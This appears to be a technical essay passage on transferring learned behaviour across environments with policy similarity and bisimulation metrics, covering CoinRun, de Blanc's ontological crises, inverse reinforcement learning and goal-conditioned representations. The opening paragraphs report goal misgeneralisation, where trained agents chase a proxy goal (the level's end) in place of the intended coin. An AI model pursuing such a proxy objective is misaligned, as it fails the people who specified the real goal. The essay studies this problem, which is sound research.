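A missing distinction can matter even when the reward stays the same. In CoinRun, another Procgen game, the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin for a reward of 10. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training.

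Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) express the condition in terms of optimal policies in *CoinRun*. A reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end have the same optimal policy on the training levels but different ones on the test levels. In their own run of the experiment, a standard agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple policy that moved right with random jumps picked it up in 55.50%, so the trained agent seems to have collected most of its coins by accident.

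None of these papers tested policy similarity embeddings on CoinRun, so what follows is an inference from the definition. Since $R$ and $R'$ have the same optimal policy on the training levels, every policy similarity distance between training states is the same under both, and so is the contrastive loss. That loss therefore doesn't encourage the network to represent the coin separately from the end of the level. In the jumping task with coloured squares, by contrast, the loss did encourage the network to keep colour, because red and green required different actions during training. The network might still encode the coin, depending on the other losses and on which features are easiest to learn.

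A reward-based metric would not help on these levels, because reaching the end and getting the coin give the same reward at the same time. Keeping value information is not enough by itself either. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the agent that estimates values had also learned a location-based proxy for the coin. But the metrics would differ if reaching the end gave a reward of 1 and some training levels had no coin. Running right would still be optimal everywhere, so two levels with the same layout would have a policy similarity distance of 0 even if only one had a coin. The π\*-bisimulation distance between their final steps would be 10, so training a network on that metric would favour representing the coin.

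More varied training would help the policy similarity metric as well. Once some coins lie elsewhere, the best actions depend on where the coin is, and the metric separates states where the coin's position calls for different actions. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly improved generalisation, even without a metric. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. For the metric to benefit, however, the policy that supplies the actions must go after the coin. If the policy comes from an agent that has learned to run to the end, the distances will reflect that agent's goal on the varied levels too.

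Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity after training. Their algorithm, ACE, compared screens from training with screens from 50 test levels, for which it had no rewards, and produced two candidate rewards that matched $R$ and $R'$. A person could then choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. After further training on the chosen candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of both candidates, without the human choice, got it in 65.42%. ACE is proprietary and the paper doesn't explain how it finds the candidates, so these figures need independent confirmation. The method started from images in which the coin was visible. If an encoder had given the same embedding to screens with and without a coin, an algorithm working from those embeddings could not have produced a candidate reward that depended on the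 coin.

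## Where could the policy for unfamiliar states come from, if not from a reward?

A policy similarity distance between a familiar state and a new one depends on the optimal actions in both. If nobody has defined a reward for the new state, an agent may have no way to find the optimal actions there. Agarwal and colleagues call their own copying scheme impractical because it needs the new environment's optimal policy, and an agent that already has that policy has no reason to copy another.

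The bisimulation metric has the same circularity, but with rewards. Computing a new state's distance from a familiar one requires knowing enough about the new state's rewards to find its value directly. Using actions instead of rewards is still circular, though it requires less knowledge, because the agent only needs to know which action is best, not by how much.

Partial knowledge of the policy rarely helps. Suppose transitions are deterministic and the best actions from two states match for the next $k$ steps but are unknown after that. The distance between the states could then be anything up to $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.9$, Theorem 1 limits a copying agent's mistakes only when the distance is below 0.53, and guaranteeing that takes 28 known steps. An agent that already knows the best actions for the next 28 steps gains little from copying an action from another state.

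### When the agent's model of the world changes

The circle is hardest to avoid after an ontology shift. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose programmers defined its goal in terms of classical physics, such as keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer have a definite meaning, and it can't plan until the goal is translated into the new model.

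De Blanc's solution is a map $\phi$ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states under that distribution. To find $\phi$, he also looks for a second map, from old states to new ones. With a good pair of maps, either model can simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also give similar predictions of what the agent will sense. De Blanc searches for maps that make the total discrepancy small, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

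This procedure uses transitions and sensor readings but no reward or policy, so the map is entirely free of reward. Reward enters only afterwards, when the agent looks up the old utilities.

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. He ran the search ten times from random starting points. The best result matched each new end square with the corresponding old one, the new second square with the old second and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated utility is 1 at the new right end and 0 elsewhere, as one would hope. If the goal had been the old second square, the same map would have given the five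 new squares utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0.

The policy similarity metric can't do this. "Right" is the best action in all four old squares. If the goal is still the right end, it is also the best action in all five new ones, so all 20 distances between old and new squares are 0. The new right end therefore matches an old square worth 1 and three old squares worth 0 equally well.

It also can't determine what the goal has become. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, the agent might aim for one step short of the right end, because the corridor is longer than it expected. If the goal is the new end square, the best action there is "right", which keeps the agent in place. If the goal is the square before it, the best action in the end square is "left". The old end square, where "right" is best, is therefore at distance 0 from the new one under the first translation and at least 1 under the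 second. The distances can't be used to choose a translation, because computing them requires having already chosen one.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and intractable for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. He leaves open the case where programmers use a single model but give utilities for only some of its states, so the agent must extend them to the rest. Four substitutes for the missing policy might help with that case, but each brings in an objective.

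### Extrapolating from states where the policy was known

A trained embedding avoids the circular step because it never computes a true distance for the new state. Agarwal and colleagues describe their metric as a way of "lifting" generalisation across inputs, an ordinary supervised learning problem, to generalisation across environments.

The embedding carries the old objective into the new environment, along with the network's learned measure of which screens are alike. In the robot tasks, the old objective had to be learned first. Agarwal and colleagues had no optimal policies for the robots, so they computed the metric from policies that DrQ had learned from rewards over 500,000 training steps. This gave PSEs the benefit of extra training, so they also compared the two methods with both starting from the pretrained policies. The average gain from PSEs was then about 60 points, compared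 with 121 when both started from random weights. An agent could therefore get part of the original advantage just by training longer on the same rewards.

Theorem 1 doesn't cover the extrapolation, because the network may not find the true nearest state. One could allow for this with an error rate. Suppose the agent copies a wrong action with probability $p$ at each step, independently of earlier steps. If its first mistake comes at step $\tau$, the average of $\gamma^\tau$ is

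$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]=\frac{p}{1-\gamma(1-p)},$$

and the lost return is at most this fraction of the largest possible return. At $\gamma=0.99$, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 limits the loss to 9%. An error rate of 1 in 100 only limits it to 50%.

But measuring $p$ requires checking the agent's actions against the right ones in new environments. In the jumping task the right actions were known everywhere, and Agarwal and colleagues chose the training settings by scoring agents on more than 50 validation tasks outside the training set. No such scores exist for states without a defined reward, so the agent would have to rely on an error rate measured in environments where the right actions were known. The rate may differ in other states, since on the narrow grid PSEs solved only tasks close to the training ones.

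The embedding can keep working after an ontology shift because its input is a screen, not a state of the agent's world model. De Blanc considers a similar option, which is to define utility on the agent's sensory inputs, since these don't change when the model does. He finds it unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about effects on the world, and a signal is only a proxy for them. The embedding has a similar weakness. Suppose an agent that collects coins learns that some coins are counterfeit but look exactly like real ones. Its new model distinguishes two kinds of state where the old model had one, but the screens are identical, so the embedding still treats both kinds alike.

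### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstrator can supply actions in the new environment without anyone writing down a reward. The metric can directly compare these demonstrations with the familiar trajectories.

If the policy comes from a demonstrator, so does the objective. A demonstrator who prefers the bell to the apple will go right in the state that offers both, and the metric will separate that state from one where the same person goes left for an apple. This avoids the circularity if the demonstrator understands the new environment and wants what the agent should want. After an ontology shift, the demonstrator also needs to know how to express the old goal in the new terms, which is the translation the agent was missing.

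If the agent had demonstrations in every new state, it could imitate them and wouldn't need the metric to choose actions. Demonstrations in only some of the new levels are more useful. Those levels become additional training environments, like the 18 in the jumping task, and an embedding can extrapolate from them to the other levels.

Another approach is to infer a reward from the demonstrations and plan with it in the new environment. Since many rewards fit the same behaviour, Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by whether they take any reward that fits, plan for the worst one, or average over them. Their own method averages over a bounded set of fitting rewards. If the expert always takes an optimal action, this average, after rescaling, is 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visited and 0 for every other action there. In states that don't appear in the demonstrations,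 their algorithm gives every action the same reward, $1/A$, where $A$ is the number of actions.

This reward, like the policy similarity metric, contains very little information about values. An agent that follows the expert earns 1 at every step, so every state the expert visits has the same value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 at $\gamma=0.9$. With five actions, an agent that stays among unvisited states earns 0.2 per step, for a discounted total of 2. Unfamiliar states therefore look worse than familiar ones only because the expert never visited them.

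Lazzati and Metelli tried their method on a ten-by-ten grid where the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. The new environment reversed the arrow actions, so "right" moved the agent left. Under the policy they obtained, the agent mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions in the cells the expert had visited. Their setting keeps the same states and changes only the transitions or the constraints, so it doesn't address new states as such. They aimed to make the best decision from the demonstrations alone, and the demonstrations give no reason to prefer any particular action in a state the expert didn't visit.

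### Using whatever policy is available

The recursion behind the policy similarity metric doesn't need an optimal policy. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues define a generalised version that compares pairs, each made up of a state and a policy:

$$d\big((x,\pi_1),(y,\pi_2)\big)=\mathrm{DIST}\big(\pi_1(x),\pi_2(y)\big)+\gamma\,W(d)\big(P^{\pi_1}(\cdot\mid x),\,P^{\pi_2}(\cdot\mid y)\big).$$

Here $\pi_2$ could be any policy that the agent can run in the new environment, with or without a reward.

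The distances are then only as informative as the policy. If the agent acts uniformly at random in both environments, all distances are 0, as in the experiment with 50% noise. They are also 0 if it always goes right. The agent could instead use its trained network's best guess at the policy, but then the distances depend on that guess. If the network wrongly matches a new state with a familiar one and copies its action, the DIST term between them is 0. If the later states are matched in the same way, the whole distance is also 0, which wrongly supports the match.

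More useful is a record of how some competent agent behaved. Mazoure, Kostrikov and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Similarity Functions*, start from a fixed dataset that a single policy $\mu$ has produced. They choose a signal $c$, called a cumulant, and estimate its discounted future total from each observation $o$:

$$G^\mu(o)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k\,c(o_k,a_k)\;\Big|\;o_0=o,\ \mu\Big].$$

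If $c$ is the reward, $G^\mu$ is essentially the value function of $\mu$. If $c$ records which action the policy takes, $G^\mu$ describes future behaviour. If $c$ records which observations appear, $G^\mu$ is a discounted count of what the agent will see.

Their method, Generalized Similarity Functions (GSF), sorts each level's observations by $G^\mu$ and divides them into equal-sized groups. A contrastive loss then pulls together observations from groups of the same rank in different levels. Mazoure and colleagues compare ranks because the totals can have very different scales in different levels. In a corridor of four rooms with a charger worth 10, the values are 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29. With a charger worth 1,000, they are 1,000, 900, 810 and 729. GSF with four groups would match the rooms of the two corridors one to one. The match is sensible for choosing actions, but an agent that copied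 values from one corridor to the other would be wrong by a factor of 100.

They chose this general form because comparing states by their actions can be misleading. In two levels of the Procgen game Climber, the underlying states and values were nearly identical, with an average normalised squared error of 0.04 between the values. But the same trained agent behaved very differently, with an average total variation distance of 0.44 between its action probabilities. When a level has several good policies, matching by action separates situations that belong together.

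Mazoure and colleagues say that their framework can recover objectives similar to earlier ones, including PSEs. Their method is to choose the reward as the cumulant and consider policies whose probabilities grow exponentially with action values, which compares "unnormalized policies". The correspondence is loose because normalising the probabilities can remove differences in value between states. For example, action values of 10 and 9 give the same probabilities as values of 1 and 0, namely 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1. An agent would need to know the difference of 9 between the two states to copy a value from one to the other.

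For their tests, they trained a PPO agent for 25 million steps on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and recorded its experience. Across the games, GSF did better than the comparison methods, including PSEs, on the full range of levels. As cumulants, rewards and observation counts worked about equally well, while action counts gave more variable results.

The formula for counting observations contains no reward, but the PPO agent learned from rewards, and its goals determine which observations it reaches. In a dataset from robots that always head for the charger, two rooms are similar if the charger is about equally far away, while a dataset from robots that clean windows would group the same rooms by their windows. Mazoure and colleagues also assume that all levels share the same transitions and rewards and differ only in how they look, so the tests give little evidence about new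 kinds of state. They leave open how to choose a cumulant in advance for other tasks.

The on-policy bisimulation metric can also use any policy, but without rewards all its distances are 0. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) prevents this by drawing each reward at random from a predicted distribution whose spread can't fall below a set minimum. Two independent draws almost always differ, so the distances stay positive. Suppose the predictor correctly gives two unrewarded states a mean reward of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The draws differ by 0.113 on average, which adds up to a distance of about 1.13 at a discount factor of 0.9. Every pair of unrewarded states with this spread gets the same distance, including a state paired with itself. The noise serves its purpose of keeping the encoder trainable until exploration finds a real reward, but it contains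 no information about which unrewarded states are alike.

### Policies for many goals

An agent could also avoid committing to one objective by learning to reach many different goals. Ghosh, Gupta and Levine (2018), in *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, train a policy $\pi(a\mid s,g)$ that takes the current state $s$ and a goal state $g$ and tries to get from one to the other. They then compare two states by how differently the policy acts when each is the goal:

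$$D_{\text{Act}}(s_1,s_2)=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,s_1)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s,s_2)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,s_2)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s,s_1)\big)\Big],$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the average runs over starting states $s$.

They illustrate this with three houses, A, B and C. A is very close to B on the map, but a car has to take a completely different road to reach it. Suppose the policy takes the correct road at a fork with probability 0.9. The sum of the two divergences is then 3.52 where two goals need different roads and 0 where they need the same road. The distance between two houses is the average of this sum over ten starting points. If the roads to A and B differ at eight of them, A and B are 2.81 apart. If the roads to B and C differ at only one, B and C are 0.35 apart.

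Unlike the policy similarity metric, which compares states as starting points, this distance compares them as goals. It is attractive because nobody has to specify which states are good. The training reward depends only on whether the agent has reached the goal, so an agent could collect it in an unfamiliar environment by exploring. Ghosh and colleagues argue that some such exploration is unavoidable, since an agent can only learn the effects of its actions by observing them.

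The resulting representation helped with tasks that the goal-reaching policy couldn't do. In one, a four-legged robot had to reach a target without crossing a dangerous area. The goal-reaching policy went straight through that area. A new policy that used the representation as its input solved the task reliably within 100 rounds of training. By then, the next best method had reached the target in only 5% of attempts. The new policy still learned from a reward for the task, but the goal-based distances made that reward easier to learn from.

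In another test, Ghosh and colleagues trained the representation in a 2-metre square and used it to guide learning in an 8-metre square. The representation helped considerably more than the other learned representations they tried. The goal-reaching policy didn't extrapolate well to new regions, so the benefit again came from an embedding working beyond the states where its policy was known. The agent still received a reward whenever it reached a goal in the larger square.

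It matters that both squares belonged to one world, because $D_{\text{Act}}$ can compare two states only from starting points where the agent can pursue either one. An old level and a new level usually share no such starting point, and neither do two models of the world with different states. Someone would first have to specify which new goal corresponds to which old one. De Blanc's map provides this correspondence for small models, but an agent with such a map can translate the old utilities directly.

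### Rooms that differ only in their wallpaper

Even with a policy for every goal, someone has to decide which goals count. For example, two rooms might each contain a piano and differ only in their wallpaper, which is striped in one and plain in the other. In either room, a robot can stay next to the piano or leave for a hall with a coin, where the run ends.

If the reward depends only on the piano and the coin, the same choice is best in both rooms. When the piano gives a reward of $p$ per step and the coin gives $q$, the robot should stay if $p/(1-\gamma)$ is greater than $q$ and leave if it is less than $q$. With a fixed rule for ties, the policy similarity distance between the rooms is therefore 0. But if each step with striped wallpaper gives a reward of 1, each step with plain wallpaper gives −1, and the coin gives 0, the robot should stay in the striped room and leave the plain one,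 so the distance is at least 1.

We can write this dependence into the metric. For a family $F$ of reward functions, let

$$d_F(x,y)=\sup_{R\in F}\,d^*_R(x,y),$$

where $d^*_R$ is the policy similarity metric for the reward $R$ and the supremum is the largest distance that any reward in the family produces, or approaches. The two rooms are at distance 0 when $F$ contains rewards on objects and at a positive distance when it also contains rewards on wallpaper.

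If the metric has to be safe for every possible reward, no states match across environments and nothing can be transferred between them, although including every reward looks like the neutral choice. One of those rewards favours "left" everywhere in one environment and "right" everywhere in the other, which puts their states as far apart as possible.

Averaging over rewards is less drastic, but the result depends on what the rewards are assigned to. For example, suppose an agent faces three one-step choices: apple or bell in $x$, apple or coin in $y$, and bell or coin in $z$, with the first-named object on the left. The table shows the average policy similarity distance over random rewards.

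| Pair of states | One reward per object | Separate rewards for each action in each state |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $y$ | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| $y$ and $z$ | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| $x$ and $z$ | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The distances in the middle column are based on the assumptions that all six orders of the objects are equally likely and that an apple is worth the same wherever it appears. The second assumption gives the distances their structure. In the right-hand column, an apple's value in $x$ is unrelated to its value in $y$, so all pairs are the same distance apart. After an ontology shift, it may be unclear what counts as an apple.

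The probabilities of the rewards matter too. Lazzati and Metelli prove that drawing every reward uniformly between −1 and 1, which seems uninformative, can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others. For example, suppose one action ends the run at once, while another leads to a second state with two actions. Because the robot can pick the better of these two, continuing is the better choice for about 62% of such rewards at $\gamma=0.9$. Lazzati and Metelli construct a distribution that makes all deterministic policies equally likely to be optimal, but it depends on the environment's transitions, and they show that the policies may not be equally likely to be optimal in another environment.

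Researchers usually judge what matters without writing down a family of rewards. To test their representation, Ghosh and colleagues chose one part of each robot's state as important and another as secondary. For the four-legged robot, these were the position of the body and the angles of the joints. The representation changed a lot when they moved the body and little when they bent the legs, which they counted as a success. It is a success if the robot has to get somewhere, but if it had to dance, the joint angles would matter most.

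De Blanc's map depends on a similar choice, which its designers make through the agent's sensors. Suppose the old and new models each contain a striped room and a plain room that are otherwise identical. If the agent can see wallpaper, matching striped with plain makes the models' predictions differ, so the search will avoid that match. If the agent can't see wallpaper, the match fits exactly as well as striped with striped, and a utility that the programmers had placed on the striped room could end up on the plain one.
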